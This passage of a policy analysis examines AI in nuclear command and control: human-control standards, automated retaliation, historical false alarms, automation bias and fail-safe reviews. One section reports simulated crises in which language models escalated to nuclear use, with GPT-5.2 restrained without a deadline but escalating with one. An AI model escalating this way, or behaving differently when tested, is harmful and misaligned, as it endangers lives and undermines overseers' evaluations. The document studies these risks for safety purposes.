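India, Israel and North Korea have made no clear public commitment to keep the decision to launch with people. Su and colleagues found no official position on AI and nuclear weapons from any of the three in October 2025, and the later statements that Kimball collected include none from them. Pakistan, the other nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is a partial exception. It endorsed the Blueprint for Action of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and Su and colleagues treat this as the only explicit link Pakistan has made between military AI and nuclear weapons.

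### Three tests of human control

Much of the vocabulary in these promises comes from UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. Three competing phrases set different tests.

A system has a "human in the loop" if it cannot carry out an action until a person does something. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Neither phrase specifies how much the person must know or how long they must have to think.

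"Meaningful human control" is more demanding but has no agreed definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. According to a 2024 UN report, states think the person needs enough information about the weapon and the situation, and must be able to exercise judgment, limit the system's tasks and targets, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off. Russia opposes defining degrees of human involvement in an international rule.

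For conventional weapons, the US Defense Department prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, to "in the loop". A commander can exercise this judgment in advance, when choosing a weapon and setting its limits. American officials avoid "in the loop" for these weapons because it suggests that somebody guides the weapon all the way to its target, which is often impossible. They use "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, where they want the stricter standard.

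An imaginary state has software that combines satellite and radar data, generates a warning that an attack is under way and selects a retaliatory strike. The president sees the warning, the selected strike and buttons to approve or reject it. She has three minutes to decide and can't examine the sensor data or ask for another option.

This system has a human in the loop, since no missile launches until its operator presses a button. It fails the test of meaningful human control, because she has too little information and cannot change the mission. Whether it allows an "appropriate" level of judgment is debatable. Its designers could argue that it does, because commanders approved the plans and the software in peacetime and the directive sets no minimum. The system complies with the Biden–Xi statement but probably breaks the 2022 promise, because no person helped inform the decision.

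Suppose the same president spends months studying the software, then sets it to fire by itself if nuclear explosions destroy the capital and all contact with the leadership ends. She understands how it works, has limited its targets and can switch it off on any day while she is alive. The system no longer has a human in the loop at launch, but it meets more of the conditions on the UN list than the first version did.

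A commitment that uses only one of these phrases therefore leaves a gap. A good one would require a person to act at the time of launch, and require that person to have the information and the freedom to refuse. One item on the UN list, the power to interrupt, needs adapting for nuclear weapons. Nobody can interrupt a ballistic missile in flight, so that power has to apply before launch.

### From statement to practice

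Five steps would turn such a promise into something that engineers and officers could follow. A state can take all of them alone.

A commitment to keep the launch decision with people would start by naming the functions it reserves for them. No government has fully explained which actions count as "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision. A workable list could include judging whether an attack is real, choosing the response, ordering it, confirming that the order is genuine, releasing the weapons and ordering a halt.

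Experts disagree about how long the list should be. Kimball would also keep AI out of selecting targets, both in war plans and during a nuclear war. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the White House, told ChinaTalk that the firm rule should protect the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He wants AI throughout the rest of NC3, especially in early warning, and expects leaders to delegate many decisions once a nuclear war has begun. His shorter list would be easier to adopt and would keep more of AI's benefits, but it offers little protection after the first nuclear explosion, when there may still be a chance to stop the war.

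The list also has to set out how much a single order authorizes. Vaddi imagines a president approving one option against an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and striking their targets without further approval. No American nuclear delivery system can do this today. McGuire would probably accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because he thinks they would add little military value. He cites American worries about Poseidon, an uncrewed Russian system, as an example of the danger.

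Engineers would then physically separate AI from launch authority. Kimball proposes that early-warning software have no connection through which it could cause a launch. This means the software's output ends at a display, and a person enters any order into a different system. He also wants automatic "firebreaks" that block escalation unless a person approves it.

Separation has limits. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that hackers can still breach a system without an internet connection, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility showed. AI that routes messages would also carry launch orders, so a state would have to prove that the software can deliver an order but cannot create or alter one. Kimball warns that the Pentagon's plan to join nuclear and conventional command systems makes mistakes of this kind more likely. Physical separation also doesn't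 stop software from misinforming a president, which calls for other safeguards.

At every reserved stage, the procedure should require a positive human action. If an officer does not answer, the process stops, and an expired timer never counts as consent. Nuclear engineering has precedents for this, such as permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Su and colleagues suggest adding a way to shut down AI that behaves dangerously, similar to one that technology companies promised for their own models in 2024. A shutdown is useful only if crews can carry on without the software, which they would have to practise.

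Each additional stage in the launch decision takes time and gives an attacker another chance to prevent retaliation. McGuire thinks leaving the first decision to the president has little downside, because the American system has backups even for an attack that kills the leadership. A state with one command bunker and a few missiles might conclude otherwise.

Someone also has to be responsible for each part of the process. The ethics committee of the French armed forces ministry recommends clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever tasks AI performs. Pakistan has proposed that states set up national bodies to investigate problems with autonomous weapons. Neither proposal is specific to nuclear launch, where holding people to account after a mistake would be too late. A named official should therefore approve each AI component of a nuclear system before it enters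 service and again whenever its function or connections change.

The legislature can also write the reserved functions into law. Kimball argues that national policies and executive orders are too easy to change. A useful law would list the functions, forbid spending on systems that take them over, and require the government to tell legislators about any exception. Much of the detail would have to stay secret, so a few legislators would need access to it. Other governments would still need a reason to believe that the state obeys the law.

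Failure at any of these steps might go unnoticed in peacetime, because the state may never have cause to use the system. Inspectors inside the government could look for several signs:

- In exercises, officers approve almost everything the software proposes, within seconds.
- The process continues when nobody responds.
- An update connects warning software to the system that drafts orders, and no official has approved the change.
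- Crews cannot complete a drill with the AI switched off.
- Nobody can name the person responsible for a component.

Outsiders would see much less. They might notice that a government has stopped repeating its promise, or has removed a word such as "informing" from it. Such changes are weak evidence by themselves, but they give other governments a reason to ask why they were made.

### The case for automating retaliation

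The serious argument for automation is that it could let a state retaliate after its leaders have been killed. An enemy that believes a surprise attack on the capital would prevent retaliation may be tempted to try one. The Soviet Union built Perimetr to remove that temptation. Once operators switched it on, the system monitored for the radiation, seismic shocks and air-pressure changes of a nuclear explosion. If the leadership fell silent, it could pass launch authority to a duty officer in a protected bunker.

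Such a system could make a crisis safer in one respect. A leader who is confident that their country would retaliate after an attack has less reason to launch on warning and can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Perimetr's sensors reacted to explosions, so a false missile alarm like the one in 1983 should not have been enough to trigger it.

That alarm is still the best-known argument for keeping people involved. The Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. Software authorized to launch on warning would have treated the warning as real unless its designers had foreseen the fault. Perimetr had a different weakness. An accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications failure could have met both its conditions, leaving the decision to one officer in a bunker with very little information. If AI replaced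 that officer, nobody would be left to question the system before it launched.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States may need an automated response of its own, because hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to react. McGuire disagrees. He thinks Russia has an automated system because its leaders do not trust their officers to carry out an order, whereas American commanders expect theirs to obey. This is a former American official's view of Russian motives, but the case for automation does depend on a state's circumstances. Automation adds most where a state has few survivable weapons, vulnerable leaders and officers it does not trust.

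A state can also ensure retaliation while leaving people in charge. It can name successors, protect its communications, put weapons on submarines or authorise senior officers to act if the leadership is gone. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances. Delegation is risky because an officer might launch without good reason, but an officer can also refuse to act on a doubtful signal. Automation therefore adds little protection for a state with reliable officers and submarines.

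### Automated threats as a means of pressure

A state could also automate nuclear use to coerce an opponent. A state's threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite its own destruction. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel shows that he can no longer swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly show that a state can no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom.

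Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to fire missiles at Russian forces or send strike aircraft against them. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did either. In one form of this threat, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected NATO's action. Both forms included confirmation from British and American intelligence that Putin had given the order.

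Schwartz and Horowitz measured a threat's credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. They measured its effectiveness by asking whether participants supported crossing it. In the first experiment, they told participants that a computer would make the final decision in place of Putin. They left this statement out of the second experiment, which made it a harder test, and used the same wording in the third, with members of parliament (MPs).

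Each member of the public saw one form of the nuclear threat, while the MPs saw both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.56 points) |
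| Opposition to crossing the red line | Higher | No significant difference | Higher (0.18 on a seven-point scale) |
| Expected risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.61 points) |

In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other threat. Among MPs, support for crossing it was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat. Yet MPs estimated about the same chance of nuclear use in both cases, at 39.1% and 38.5%. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine that nobody can bargain with, or may have expected the public to forgive them more readily for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

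Making a vague threat openly nuclear had more consistent effects than automation did. In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought nuclear use likely rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after a nuclear one. Nuclear threats also hardened the public against Russia, raising support for military spending and lowering support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to this backlash, so a leader who had already decided to make a nuclear threat might see little reason not to automate it.

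In summarising their results, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the automated threats more credible and more effective. However, the MPs, who are closest to real decision-makers, did not find them more credible. In reality, if a government announced that a computer was in charge, its enemy could not easily tell whether the system was on or whether the leader could still override it. The scenario removed this problem. The experiments show that an aggressive leader might be tempted to automate, but they do not establish whether the threat would work.

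A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would not stop a leader willing to invade a NATO member. But it could make preparations to automate launches harder to justify at home, and give other states a clear breach to respond to before a crisis begins.

### Would any leader hand over the decision?

Some critics think there is no real danger that leaders will hand the decision to launch to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that political leaders trust their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, holds the authority to launch. Armed forces also have little use for AI here, since most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. On this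 view, Biden and Xi found it easy to rule out giving AI the decision because neither would have considered it.

The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, because China's most secret work is unlikely to appear in public requests, but it fits the rest of the public record. McGuire's recollections also support the critics. When he suggested in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Defense Department officials wondered why anyone would use AI that way.

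Perimetr is an obvious counterexample, but an incomplete one because an officer remained in the sequence. It does show that leaders may be willing to delegate what happens after their death, since they give up no power while they are alive. Authoritarian rule could even make delegation more likely, because a ruler who fears disloyal officers may prefer a machine that obeys. This is McGuire's explanation for the Russian system. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent may also find the loss of control useful.

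The statement with China was harder to obtain than the commentary suggests. Vaddi recalls that the United States worked on it for a couple of years. The commentary favors putting such effort into limiting hypersonic weapons instead, which shorten the time for a decision. But the work got Washington a rare public statement on nuclear policy from Beijing, and both sides can now ask each other what the words require. There is little sign so far that they have. Kimball notes that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice.

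The objection is strongest against promises that cover only the final decision, because no state is known to be handing that decision to AI. It is much weaker against the 2022 wording, which also covers informing leaders and carrying out their orders. Governments are considering AI for those functions, so a rule on them could change what governments build. A government that has already promised to keep the final decision with people would gain little by repeating the promise. It would do better to define which functions are reserved for people and build the barriers at home. Even the narrow promise is worth requesting from India, Israel and North Korea, provided that the request does not take diplomatic time away from measures that would reduce more risk.

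## Protecting warning, advice and time to decide

Even under a rule that only a person may order a launch, software can affect what that person knows, which options they see and how long they have to think. It may falsely warn of an attack, and people under pressure may accept the warning too readily. It may draft a list of responses that leaves out waiting or calling the other side. It can also speed up every step before the decision, which may lead planners to expect a faster decision as well.

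A leader may not know that AI played any part in the information they receive. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that a huge number of other military systems feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. He worries most about these indirect routes. A summary that a language model wrote for an ordinary intelligence office could pass through several systems and reach the president as established fact.

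### The false alarms of 1960 and 1983

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for such attacks. The warning came with a certainty of 99.9%, according to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says dozens of missiles were reported. The radar had picked up its own signal bouncing off the rising moon. Accounts of the next few minutes differ. In some, officers calmly checked the system and dismissed the warning, while others describe near panic.

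The radar was working when it detected a large object coming over the horizon where an attack would appear, but its designers had not thought of the moon. Scientists fixed the problem within weeks, but only because it had already happened once. A warning model that learns from past launches can also misread an event unlike any in its training data.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellites reported five American missiles to the bunker where Stanislav Petrov was on duty. As RFE/RL recounts, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and tension with Washington was high. Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command.

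Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he had doubts about the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* explains that the satellites had mistaken sunlight glinting off cloud tops for missiles. If software had reduced the warning to a single verdict, Petrov might not have seen how few missiles it involved.

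Computers can also produce false alarms without a misleading sensor signal. On 9 November 1979, NORAD reported a Soviet attack, and President Carter's national security adviser was about to call him when the warning turned out to be false. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the cause was apparently routine testing of an overworked computer system, while Wright blames a training tape. Failed computer chips caused more false alarms in 1980.

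People caught all of these errors in time, but that is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. A false alarm would be hardest to catch during a war or a severe crisis, when officers already expect an attack.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The numbers in this example do not describe any real system.

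Suppose software examines suspicious events, such as a sudden flash of heat or an unexplained radar track, and 1 in 100,000 of them is a nuclear attack. The software detects 99% of attacks and wrongly raises the alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless events. Out of 10 million events, 100 are attacks, and the software detects 99 of them. The harmless events produce about 10,000 false alarms. Therefore, only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

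Now suppose that better AI makes false alarms ten times rarer. There would then be about 1,000 false alarms for every 99 real ones. About 9% of alarms would be real, which is a large improvement, but most would still be false.

If a second AI program checks the first using the same sensor data, whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second. Suppose the second program repeats 90% of the first one's false alarms and confirms 99% of its correct ones. When the two agree, the chance of a real attack rises only from 1% to 1.1%. A separate sensor with the same error rates as the first program, but whose errors were independent of that program's, would raise it to 91%.

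| Illustrative case | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One system, false alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless events | 1% |
| The same system with ten times fewer false alarms | 9% |
| The first system plus a second AI reading the same data | 1.1% |
| The first system plus a fully independent sensor | 91% |
| The first system in a crisis, when 1 event in 1,000 is an attack | 50% |

The last row shows how much a crisis matters. The software and the alarm are the same as in the first row, but an attack was more likely before the alarm. Estimating that starting probability takes political judgment, because no sensor can measure it. A leader who overestimates the enemy's hostility will also trust the alarm too much.

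Full independence is also harder to achieve than the table suggests. A satellite and a radar use different physics, but their reports may pass through the same computer, as they did at NORAD. Someone who hacked that computer could make both sensors appear to confirm an attack.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice from a machine, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is right. In the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey, nuclear specialists ranked automation bias under time pressure among the top risks, but there have been few experiments with military participants.

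In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested how well 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, the cadets did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a suggestion and could then change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct.

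They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The 702 came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9%. These shares are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Both groups also left their answer unchanged after correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion but accept that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

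Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as "still in testing" (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. However, in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who rely on a tool's reputation for good testing could be misled if that reputation is undeserved.

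These results suggest that training may help, but they don't prove it. The cadets differed from the public in more than their training, including in having been selected by the academy, and the public sample answered three years earlier. Identifying aircraft in a survey is also very different from judging a missile warning. The experiment did not test the second form of automation bias, in which an operator overlooks an attack or a faulty sensor because the software raised no alarm.

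Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors from over-relying on a machine when it is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, operators would get less practice at doubting the system.

Teaching people to distrust machines is not a solution. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

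### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how language models might behave in the conference before a nuclear decision by casting them as leaders or advisers in invented crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models of the time escalated in wargames, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models tested.

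*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises run at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models, or two copies of one model, led fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. An accident rule sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

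At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice. In the main text, Payne attributes both cases to the accident rule, which had raised lesser nuclear actions to the maximum, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choice.

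GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it crossed that threshold in every game and won six out of eight against other models. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have concluded that it was restrained. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

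The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won outright. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory, while a nuclear strike could win the game. No humans played under the same rules, so the 95% figure cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

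In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the instructions tell the model that its leaders expect it to win, that a nuclear launch wins immediately and that the enemy cannot retaliate. They do not mention civilians. A recommendation to launch under these conditions reveals little about what a model would advise in a real crisis, where retaliation would be the main concern. Still, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, in what was meant to be the same situation.

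*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They put each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

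Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Across all models, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Adding the sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

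The most useful finding for anyone choosing a tool is that models often answered the same escalation question differently. All five attempts gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

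Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with each other just as much. The five fixed options also left out some of the most useful responses in a crisis, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information.

Simulations like these can show that a model's advice changes when there is a deadline, when the language is different, or when the same question is asked again. This is a strong reason to keep that model out of a nuclear conference, where there may be time for only one answer. But neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had a person read the model's advice and decide what to do, so their results don't measure how often a leader would follow bad advice. A real tool would also have its own instructions, data and safeguards, and might behave better or worse than the underlying model.

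### Limiting what AI assesses and proposes

A government can limit AI by task. In attack assessment, it could let software detect objects, filter sensor data and flag faults, but require officers to judge whether an attack is under way. Agahi thinks AI may be effective at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context to tell whether a launch is a genuine threat.

A stricter rule would keep AI out of early warning altogether, but that would also rule out using it as a filter. A looser rule would let AI give a verdict for officers to review, but they would have only minutes to do so and would have to resist automation bias. The middle course, which lets AI classify possible missiles but not judge intent, is the most convincing because engineers can test a classifier on many real launches, while there are almost no past nuclear crises on which to test judgments of intent.

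For target selection, the main choice is when to allow AI. Staff have weeks to check a proposed target against the original intelligence in peacetime planning, but they may have only minutes during a crisis. A government could allow AI in peacetime planning but forbid its use to generate new targets or strike options during a crisis, so that the president chooses only from plans that people have already examined. This would leave the president less flexibility if the crisis did not fit any of those plans.

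Conventional war has already shown the danger of acting on unchecked intelligence. During the war with Iran, in which American forces used AI to identify targets, a strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning against relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them.

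Every list of options that software helps to draft should include taking no military action, waiting for more evidence and contacting the other side. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some escalation questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of answers. The alternatives they gave mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, so a short fixed list can leave out reasonable courses of action. A named officer should also write the case for restraint, because software could still present it last or describe it in the weakest terms.

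Shanahan proposes that American leaders require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment used in developing nuclear options. A state can adopt this rule alone and at little expense. It is hard to decide how far back to trace the AI's contribution, and if every briefing carries the same label, leaders will soon ignore it. A better label would show which claims depend on AI and whether a person has checked them against the original source.

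### Sensors, displays, dissent and training

The base-rate example suggests buying different kinds of sensors before buying more software to interpret the existing ones. A state could also turn the American practice of looking for agreement between sensors into a firm rule, so that officers could not report an attack to the president until two kinds of sensor agreed. This would guard against another false alarm like the one caused by the moonrise, but radar detects a missile later than satellites do, so waiting for it would use up part of the time available. An enemy could also block the warning by destroying one kind of sensor. The rule would therefore need an exception for lost sensors, which officers would be using when their information was worst.

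Displays can mislead even when every number on them is correct. The first system in the example raises no alarm for 999 out of 1,000 harmless events, so an engineer could truthfully describe it as 99.9% reliable on those events. A president might take this to mean that an alarm makes an attack 99.9% certain, when the real chance is 1%. A display should therefore show which sensors detected something, which did not, what data is missing and how often similar alarms have been false. It should not present a probability of attack as though a sensor had measured it.

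Operators could ask a language model the same question several times and show any disagreement among its answers. This would have exposed much of the instability that Jensen and colleagues found. But agreement among one model's answers is not independent confirmation, for the same reason that agreement from a second AI reading the same data is not.

Dissenting analysis means giving someone the job of arguing that the alarm is false or that waiting is better. A second program could draft objections quickly, but it would have the same blind spots as the first if it used the same data. A person is a better choice if they can see the raw sensor data and speak directly to the leader. Petrov argued that a Soviet alarm was false, although that was not his assigned job. People may get used to a formal dissenter's objections and stop listening, so exercises should include cases in which the dissenter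 is right.

Crews also need to practise with software that raises false alarms, software that misses real attacks, and software that is right when their own instincts are wrong. The people who make the final decision need this practice too. West Point trains its cadets in AI, but a newly elected president may have had no such training.

### A minimum time to decide

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Wright estimates that the president would have perhaps 10 of those minutes to decide after a credible warning. A government could set a minimum time between the warning and any order to launch. It would have to decide how long that time should be, and whether the rule covers every launch or only those based on sensor data alone.

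A minimum of five minutes would fit within the ten minutes the president has to decide, but it might not leave time to find an unfamiliar fault. A minimum of 30 minutes would usually allow much more checking, but the warheads would arrive before it ended, so it would end launch on warning in practice. Against missiles from a nearby submarine, even five minutes might be too long. A minimum time therefore works best as a modest safeguard within launch on warning, or as one way of giving up launch on warning.

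Governments also have to decide how to use the time AI saves. Shanahan reports that General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. If AI takes two minutes off the assessment, the president could have 12 minutes to decide instead of 10. But commanders could instead shorten the whole sequence, leaving the president with no extra time. A written rule reserving the saved minutes for checking and deliberation would cost almost nothing.

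### Moving away from launch on warning

The safeguards above make it less likely that a leader will believe a false alarm. A state that gives up launch on warning no longer has to decide whether an alarm is real before the missiles would arrive.

There are two main ways to do this. A president can remove the option from war plans while leaving the missiles ready to fire. This is quick and reversible, but other states can't see the change, and a president could still order a launch in a panic. The stronger way is to physically take the missiles off alert, so that crews need hours or days to prepare them.

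Wright argued in 2015 that the United States should take its missiles off alert. Its submarines could retaliate even after an attack, so it did not need to fire its land-based missiles on warning. He also thought American practice encouraged China to adopt launch on warning, relying on a new warning system that was bound to have faults of its own. China has since built up its early warning, which makes that concern more pressing, though it is hard to know how much American policy influenced Beijing.

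Defenders of launch on warning argue that it protects deterrence. An enemy has less reason to attack missile silos if it expects the missiles to be launched before its warheads arrive. If the United States promised not to launch on warning, an enemy might hope to destroy the silos and disrupt the command system in one strike. If both sides took missiles off alert, they might rush to make them ready again in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack.

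AI adds to this case, since a state that gave up launch on warning because it trusted its submarines to survive an attack might regret the decision if AI later made them easier to find.

Another objection is that better AI warning could give leaders more time without any change of posture, because faster analysis would leave more of the 30 minutes for the decision. Software could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, as Agahi describes, and rule out some false alarms before they reach the president. These benefits are real, and a state that waits for an explosion would still want them, because good warning helps it protect its leaders and disperse its forces.

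However, they are not a substitute for changing posture. In the illustrative example, cutting false alarms tenfold still left ten out of eleven alarms false. Better software also helps most with causes that engineers already know about, and they had not anticipated that the moon would set off a false alarm, as it did in 1960. Leaders who trust an improved system may even be more willing to launch on its warning.

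The case for removing launch on warning from nuclear plans is strongest for a state with submarines that an enemy can't find and communications that would survive an attack, and much weaker for one that relies on a few silos and a single command bunker. The United States is closer to the first, so it has good reason to make this change. Taking its missiles off alert is a bigger step, because a president could not reverse it quickly if submarines became easier to track.

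## Testing AI and reviewing nuclear systems for accidental use

A government that limits AI in warning and launch systems still has to find out whether the limits work. It can do this without other states, through software testing and fail-safe reviews. Testers can examine software before it enters service and after each change. In a fail-safe review, people from outside the nuclear forces search the whole system, including its staff and procedures, for ways it could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use.

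### How a fail-safe review works

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault in it leads to a harmless outcome. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) cites a 1958 memorandum by the US Air Force's chief of staff as one of the first known uses of the term for nuclear weapons. The Air Force wanted to launch its aircraft in response to an alarm without committing them to an attack. Crews would continue to the target only if they received a specific instruction, so a crew whose radio failed would turn back instead of attacking.

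The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives three modern examples of safeguards: coded locks, switches that prevent a detonation even if other safety steps fail, and a rule that nobody can launch or detonate a weapon alone. Berghofer distinguishes such safeguards from the practice of reviewing them. A lock that was secure in 1990 may be vulnerable to hackers now, and a state will not find out unless it checks.

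The two American reviews, together with the advice in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, suggest a sequence like this:

1. Mandate. The legislature or the head of government orders the review and sets its scope. The second American review covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack.
2. Appointment. The defence minister sets up a committee whose members may see secret material but do not work in the nuclear forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends including scientists and people from private companies.
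3. Mapping. The committee traces how warnings, advice and orders move through the system and lists the safeguards at each point.
4. Search. For each safeguard, members work out what would happen if it broke, if an operator made a mistake, or if an insider or a hacker attacked it.
5. Report. The government receives the findings and recommendations, and legislators get a classified briefing. The public learns very little.
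6. Correction. The government gives each fault to a named official, with money and a deadline, and legislators check on progress.
7. Repetition. A new committee starts again after a set period or a major change.

The mapping, search and correction steps sketch what the job requires. They are not a record of how the American committees worked.

Reviewers have to assess both protection against unauthorised use and the "timely, reliable execution" of a genuine order, as the first American committee had to. These aims can conflict. An extra code on a submarine's missiles makes it harder for a rogue crew to fire them, but it could also stop a legitimate launch if the code never arrives. If a committee ignored this second danger, the armed forces could easily reject its recommendations.

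### What the American reviews achieved

The United States is the only nuclear-armed state publicly known to have carried out comprehensive fail-safe reviews. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, chose the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick to chair the first, which ran from 1990 to 1992. The one concrete result Berghofer identifies is that the US Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines in the late 1990s. This shows that a review can change the weapons themselves, although the change took years and nobody can say whether it prevented a launch.

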